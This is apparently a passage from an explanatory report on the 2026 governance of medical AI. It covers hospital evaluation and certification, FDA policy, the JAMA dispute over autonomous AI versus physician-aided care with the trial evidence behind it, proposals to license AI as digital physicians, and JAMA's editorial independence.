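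Small hospitals would find evaluation and monitoring hardest. They are more likely to buy a finished product and trust the vendor's assurances. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, according to *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, 2026), a JAMA opinion article about the Joint Commission and CHAI guidance. Cohen is also an author of the Summit Report. The article cites research which found that 61% of hospitals using AI had checked its accuracy on their own data, and only 44% had checked it for bias.

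Palmieri and colleagues question whether thousands of hospitals should repeat the same work. A hospital can rely on a state license instead of assessing every new physician's competence from scratch, but no comparable authority exists for AI. Central evaluation would spare small hospitals the most expensive task, but it could not replace every local check. The four health systems that tested Epic's updated sepsis alert needed very different thresholds to catch the same share of cases. It would be sensible to study benefits to patients across many hospitals and leave each hospital to check accuracy and settings.

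Hospitals also differ on whether evaluating a new tool requires the ethical review that applies to research on people. Some treat evaluation as quality improvement, which is exempt. Others regard it as research, because the benefit is uncertain and the results are meant to help future patients. The distinction could discourage good evaluation, because a hospital might be able to switch on an alert everywhere without research review, yet need approval to introduce the same alert in random order to learn whether it works. Angus and colleagues do not resolve the question, and they warn that whichever body oversees AI may lack the expertise.

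### Who wrote the recommendations

Seven of the 51 authors work for technology companies, three at Microsoft and one each at Google, Apple, Meta and Epic. One other works for CHAI and one for the Joint Commission. Two academic authors, Suchi Saria and Nigam Shah, sit on CHAI's board and have their own health companies. Seven authors are editors at JAMA or the JAMA Network but, according to the disclosures, took no part in decisions about the manuscript.

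These interests matter because the Summit Report describes the partnership between the Joint Commission and CHAI as a step toward a comprehensive monitoring system. The report also proposes federal funding for hospitals and researchers, but it does not propose charging developers to fund independent evaluation.

Including these authors makes sense because companies know how their tools work and control information that evaluators need, and hospitals cannot carry out the plan without their cooperation. The report does not simply promote their interests. Its criticism that monitoring standards neglect effectiveness applies to CHAI's own proposals, and its call for more regulation of consumer and business tools could be costly for several of the companies. Still, readers should look for independent support for the recommendations that would benefit the authors' employers.

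Concern about industry influence has already affected policy. CHAI proposed a network of private laboratories to test algorithms for hospitals. The Biden administration favored the approach, but the Trump administration opposes it. Palmieri and colleagues describe a fear that an "industry-heavy coalition" could entrench dominant vendors and act as an unofficial regulator.

### The certification scheme

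The Joint Commission and CHAI announced their partnership in June 2025 and followed the September guidance with detailed playbooks and a certification program in June 2026. Certification is voluntary and open to any US health care organization, even one without Joint Commission accreditation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. It covers how an organization manages AI and does not certify individual tools.

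One of its five areas includes monitoring and validating "effectiveness" as well as safety, which partly addresses the Summit Report's criticism. How fully it does so depends on what reviewers ask hospitals to show. Ken Grubbs of the Joint Commission told Healthcare Dive that hospitals should keep a register of their AI products, track changes and monitor them as they would any quality program. Neither Grubbs nor William Walders, the commission's digital chief, described a requirement to compare patients treated with and without a tool.

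The commission also loosened its requirements to suit small and rural hospitals. It had considered prescribing who should sit on an AI committee, but Walders noted that staff at some hospitals fill several roles, such as a chief operating officer who also fixes the boiler. This makes certification more accessible, but small hospitals still lack the patients or statisticians they would need to measure effectiveness.

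The guidance may affect even hospitals that do not seek certification. Palmieri and colleagues expect courts to consider it when deciding whether a hospital took reasonable care. A hospital that cannot afford to comply could therefore face greater legal risk, although courts may take its limited resources into account.

### FDA policy since the report

On September 30, 2025, two weeks before the Summit Report appeared, the FDA asked for comments on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use. Like the Summit Report, the agency acknowledged the limits of testing devices mainly on old data or fixed benchmarks, according to Medical Device Network. The request sought ideas about data sources and monitoring methods, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, but a request for comments does not create or fund a data network.

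The FDA did not seek public comment before it relaxed its rules on decision-support and wellness software in January 2026, according to FDA Law Blog. The commissioner at the time said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation." The same day, the agency withdrew its guidance on international principles for the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Akin Gump. These changes may bring useful tools to patients sooner, but they leave more of the evaluation to hospitals and developers.

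The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices comes closer to the Summit Report's approach. Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA paper proposes judging risk on two scales: how independently the device acts, from offering information to acting unsupervised, and how much harm a wrong output could cause. A chatbot that explains a routine test result would rank low on both, and one that prescribed powerful drugs by itself would rank high.

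After benchmark tests, developers could confirm that a device works by testing it on past patient data, running it on live cases without showing clinicians the output, having it interview standardized patients, or asking clinicians to judge its answers. A prospective clinical study is another option, but according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA does not suggest that every device would need one. Most of these methods measure the quality of a device's answers, and only a prospective study with a suitable comparison group could show that the device improves patient outcomes.

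The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This fits the Summit Report's view that a tool's full effects emerge only in use. But the monitoring methods under discussion are repeated benchmark tests, clinicians' review of sample outputs and checks for declining performance. These could show that a device was getting worse, but not whether it had ever helped patients. Lenz adds that the FDA has been reluctant to do this for other devices and that its ideas for monitoring may require new legal powers.

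The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. That would relieve small hospitals of much of the burden, but it would also leave companies to judge products they profit from unless someone independent checked the results.

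The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two risk scales but warns that poorly calibrated rules could delay useful products and discourage investment. The FDA has not chosen between these positions. Its discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) suggests that formal guidance could be several steps away.

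## The 2026 dispute over care by AI without a physician

On August 17, 2026, JAMA published an opinion article, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, which argues that AI alone may soon give better care than physicians, even those who use AI. Two of its four authors are at the University of Pennsylvania: Ezekiel Emanuel, an oncologist, bioethicist and former White House health policy adviser, and Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow. The other two are Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist, and his son, Neal Khosla, who runs Curai Health, an online primary care company.

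Emanuel and his coauthors reject the AMA's idea of augmented intelligence for "cognitive" work, meaning thinking rather than physical procedures. They reviewed studies published since January 2024 and concluded that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" medical workflows by 2030.

The table pairs each task with evidence the authors cite. The figures come from two summaries for clinicians, Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) and epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026).

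| Task | AI system and test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Getting relevant information from patients | Google's AMIE, 159 simulated consultations | Favorable ratings for drawing out complaints: AI 97%, physicians 50% |
| Listing possible diagnoses | OpenAI's o3, 377 complex cases | Correct diagnosis ranked first: AI 60%, 20 internists 15.9% (on 302 of the cases) |
| Choosing diagnostic tests | Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, 56 difficult cases | AI reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often, at 19.1% lower cost |
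| Prescribing treatment that follows guidelines | AMIE, the same consultations | Appropriate treatment: AI 90%, physicians 37% |
| Managing chronic diseases | A voice-based system that adjusted insulin doses, in a randomized trial | Median time to the best dose: AI 15 days, usual care more than 56 days |

The conditions of some of these comparisons favored the AI. In the Microsoft test, for example, the physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Only the insulin trial in this table treated real patients, and it measured how long it took to find a dose.

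The authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations and that physicians matched or beat AI in a few recent studies, including on cases with atypical features. But they dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That reasoning is sound if newer models are better at the same tasks, but it is less convincing for their claim about physicians who work with AI, because physicians have also gained experience with it. In the AMA's 2026 survey, 81% of physicians reported using AI professionally, more than double the share in 2023.

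### Why a physician's check could lower accuracy

Emanuel and his coauthors argue that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, having a physician review its answers will probably make the results worse. They cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, which found that combining people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI but worsened them when the AI was better. They make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably outperformed physicians.

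An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an AI tool is right in 80 of 100 cases. A physician checks every answer, corrects 40% of the wrong ones and overrules 4% of the right ones. The physician fixes eight errors and introduces about three, so together they get about 85 cases right. If a better tool is right in 95 cases, the same physician fixes two errors and introduces about four, which leaves about 93 right. At these rates, checking stops helping once the tool is right about 91% of the time.

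The paper gives two reasons to expect physicians to make bad corrections to AI. People often distrust advice from an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate, and highly trained experts distrust it most. Physicians who rely on AI may also lose the skills they need to check it.

But both rates in the example can change. If better training or software cut the physician's mistaken overrulings from 4% to 1%, checking would help until the tool was right nearly 98% of the time. Average accuracy also treats all errors alike. A physician who catches the few errors that could kill someone may make care safer even if slightly fewer cases are right overall.

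### The GPT-4 trial

The article's most striking clinical example of this effect is a randomized trial run in late 2023 and published in JAMA Network Open as *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). Half of the 50 US physicians in the trial could use GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models, along with their usual references, while the other half had only the references. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases adapted from real patients. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

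The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was two percentage points (95% confidence interval, −4 to 8). As the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, this interval rules out a large benefit from GPT-4 but not a modest one. The researchers also ran the six cases through GPT-4 by itself three times, and its median score was 92%.

GPT-4 alone therefore did much better than physicians who had access to it, but the trial did not establish why. The researchers had refined their instructions to GPT-4 in advance, whereas the physicians wrote their own. Of the 50 physicians, 29 had never used such a chatbot or used one less than once a month. The physicians may have asked poor questions, which would call for training or better software, or they may have ignored good answers, which would support Emanuel's argument.

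GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without AI, but this estimate is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2 to 30 points. Clinicians had already selected and summarized the facts of each case, so GPT-4 did not have to interview or examine patients. Goh and colleagues warned against reading the trial as support for AI diagnosis without a physician's oversight.

### The emergency department study

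*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), published in Science on April 30, tested OpenAI's o1, a newer type of model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. One of the paper's six experiments used the records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. o1 and two experienced physicians each listed possible diagnoses from the information available at three points in the visit. Two other physicians scored the lists and could seldom tell which came from AI.

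The table shows how often each list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by an emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The lead o1 held over the physicians was largest at triage, when the least information was available. It was right for 51 patients, while the two physicians were right for 42 and 38. By admission, its lead over the first physician had shrunk to two patients, and the differences were no longer statistically significant.

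No physicians used o1 in this experiment, so the results cannot show whether physicians with o1 would do better or worse than o1 alone. Another experiment partly answers this question, using five cases about treatment decisions from *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a companion to the GPT-4 trial with 92 physicians. Physicians without AI had a median score of 34%, those with GPT-4 scored 41%, and GPT-4 alone scored 42%. In this experiment, physicians' involvement did not noticeably lower GPT-4's score.

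An early version of o1 later scored 89% by itself on the same cases. This shows how fast the models improved, but it is not a fair comparison with physicians working with AI, because those physicians had only GPT-4, an older model.

Neither the GPT-4 trial nor the Science study measured whether patients recovered sooner, suffered less harm or lived longer. Brodeur and colleagues call the emergency experiment a proof of concept, partly because emergency staff must often decide whom to treat first and whom to admit before they have a diagnosis. The model also worked only from text. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield noted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the study did not examine whether errors were more common in groups such as older patients or people who don't speak English.

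The researchers titled a 2024 draft *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, but became more cautious and dropped "superhuman" from the published title. Adam Rodman, a senior author who also worked on the GPT-4 trial, said in Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows* that the results do not support companies that want to remove doctors or minimize their supervision. He told Narang (2026) in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* that simply deploying such a model would not necessarily improve patient care.

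### The replies to the JAMA article

In Littrell's *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* (2026), the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, objected that some of the studies behind the article were simulations. The authors largely accept this. In an interview for Southwick's *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), Emanuel said that few of the studies took place in real clinical care, and blamed the lack of a suitable system for regulation, liability and payment. That may explain why evidence from clinical care is scarce, but it does not strengthen the existing studies.

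Whyte also raised a broader objection in an interview for *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026), questioning whether performing a diagnostic test counts as practicing medicine, which he called an art. He wrote elsewhere that Emanuel might be right about the tasks, but that medicine is more than a collection of them. This objection limits what the article can establish but does not refute it, because a patient might still do best if AI made the diagnosis and a physician handled the rest.

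*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* focuses on how to measure quality. Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), argues that decades of work on health care quality have shown that better processes do not always produce better outcomes. He cites a randomized trial of AI decision support in Kenyan primary care clinics. The software improved clinicians' records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures.

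The Kenyan trial supports Ranji's demand for evidence about outcomes. But it tested AI as an aid to clinicians, so it does not show how AI would perform alone. Emanuel could cite it as another disappointing result for clinicians using AI.

Robert Wachter, also of UCSF, had argued in a recent book that physicians aided by AI would provide the best care. Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, agrees that AI often outperforms physicians when given well-chosen facts, and expects it to learn to find those facts itself. But he thinks the JAMA authors undervalue the other things physicians do for patients. He had also cited an Oxford study in which laypeople using AI reached worse diagnoses than AI working alone from written cases.

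In a response that Wachter published, Emanuel and Baker-Butler argue that the Oxford participants were relaying somebody else's symptoms and lost important details. They cite a study of 461 real patient visits in which an AI system first questioned the patient in an online chat and recommended treatment. Physicians who had access to the AI's recommendations then saw the patient and made their own, which were worse. The study is better evidence than a simulation, but it compares recommendations rather than patients' health.

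Emanuel and Baker-Butler also argue that critics ignore the harm physicians already cause, and cite an estimate of about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year. A fair comparison needs the error rates of both physicians and AI. But Emanuel told Southwick that nobody knows precisely how often physicians misdiagnose patients, which makes it hard to judge when AI has become safer.

The AMA and five groups representing family physicians, pediatricians, obstetricians and gynecologists, internists, and surgeons joined the wider debate by signing the American College of Physicians' *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026), dated October 1. Littrell reports their view that describing AI as inherently better informed than physicians diminishes physicians' expertise and could undermine patients' trust.

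The statement named no one and followed remarks by Health and Human Services Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had praised AI second opinions as "much better informed than any doctor in the country." It was therefore not a direct reply to JAMA. It took a position on physicians' responsibilities and presented no new evidence about accuracy.

### Financial interests

Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and Curai Health, and Neal Khosla is Curai's chief executive. *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a polemic on the Australian medical news site The Medical Republic, reports that Emanuel is also a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with health care holdings.

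These interests are relevant to the argument because Curai could benefit if regulators allowed care without a physician, and both the GPT-4 trial and the Science study tested OpenAI's models. Other researchers conducted the studies, so these interests do not make the results wrong, but they give readers a reason to check which studies the authors chose and how they explained away contrary results. The AMA also has an interest, because it represents physicians whose work and income autonomous AI could threaten.

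### Licensing AI as a digital physician

The Summit Report had already raised the idea that states might license AI agents as digital physicians. An AI agent is software that can plan and carry out a series of steps by itself. A license would address one of the problems Emanuel describes, since current rules are generally based on a human clinician being responsible for care.

Other JAMA Network articles have developed the idea. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, published in JAMA Internal Medicine, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) asked whether it was time to license AI. Alon Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel published a detailed proposal in JAMA in April 2026, four months before Wachter and Emanuel disagreed in public.

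Bergman explained the proposal in an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. An AI system would first have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination, and pass any relevant specialty exams. It would then treat a set number of patients under supervision, while clinicians reviewed its cases. A successful system would receive a license for specific tasks in a specific setting, such as taking histories and recommending next steps without prescribing. It would have to renew the license every year or two.

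Bergman wants a new federal office to issue these licenses and advises states not to certify clinical competence themselves. Some groups prefer state control. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, would make autonomous AI a new class of health care provider. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would also declare that regulations must not protect the economic interests of human clinicians. Utah already lets AI prescribe some drugs.

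Licensing would not by itself provide the evidence that the Summit Report calls for. Language models already do well on licensing exams, so the supervised period would be the more demanding test. But reviewers who judge an AI system's decisions still measure how well it performs tasks, so the licensing body would also have to require a controlled study of patients' outcomes.

The Summit Report and Emanuel's article both acknowledge a shortage of evidence from real care, but they differ mainly in how they respond to it. The Summit Report proposes ways to measure whether tools help patients, while Emanuel and his coauthors use performance on tasks to predict which kind of care will be best.

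Physicians also disagree about whether greater accuracy would be enough to justify care by AI without a physician. In UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), Andrew Parsons and Rodman, who both worked on the GPT-4 trial, argue that physicians must remain accountable for treatment decisions even if AI becomes better at diagnosis. A license could define what an AI system may do, but lawmakers would still have to decide who is responsible for its mistakes.

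### JAMA's independence from the AMA

In January 1999, the AMA dismissed JAMA's editor, George Lundberg, after he published a survey of college students' views on sex while President Bill Clinton's impeachment trial was under way. The AMA accepted formal limits on its control of the journal later that year. Under the governance plan it adopted, the editor in chief is responsible for editorial content. A seven-member oversight committee evaluates the editor and is meant to protect the position from pressure by AMA executives.

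JAMA's decision to publish Emanuel's article is consistent with those rules, since the article directly challenged the policy of JAMA's owner and the AMA's chief executive had to answer it in public like any other critic. The AMA's *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), a draft submitted in March, called for model legislation to stop the national federation of medical boards from enabling independent licenses for AI. JAMA published Bergman's proposal to license AI the next month, which is also consistent with the rules.

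These articles show that the editors can publish views the AMA opposes, but they cannot prove that the AMA never influences the journal. Outsiders do not see which articles the editors reject or authors decide not to submit. An article that threatened the AMA's income might also be a harder test of the journal's independence than one that contradicted the AMA's position on AI.

Independence from the AMA does not guarantee good editorial judgment. The Medical Republic criticizes JAMA for giving a prominent platform to authors who could profit from their conclusions. It also reports that JAMA called the opinion article a "peer-reviewed study" in its press release, and that Forbes described it as new research.
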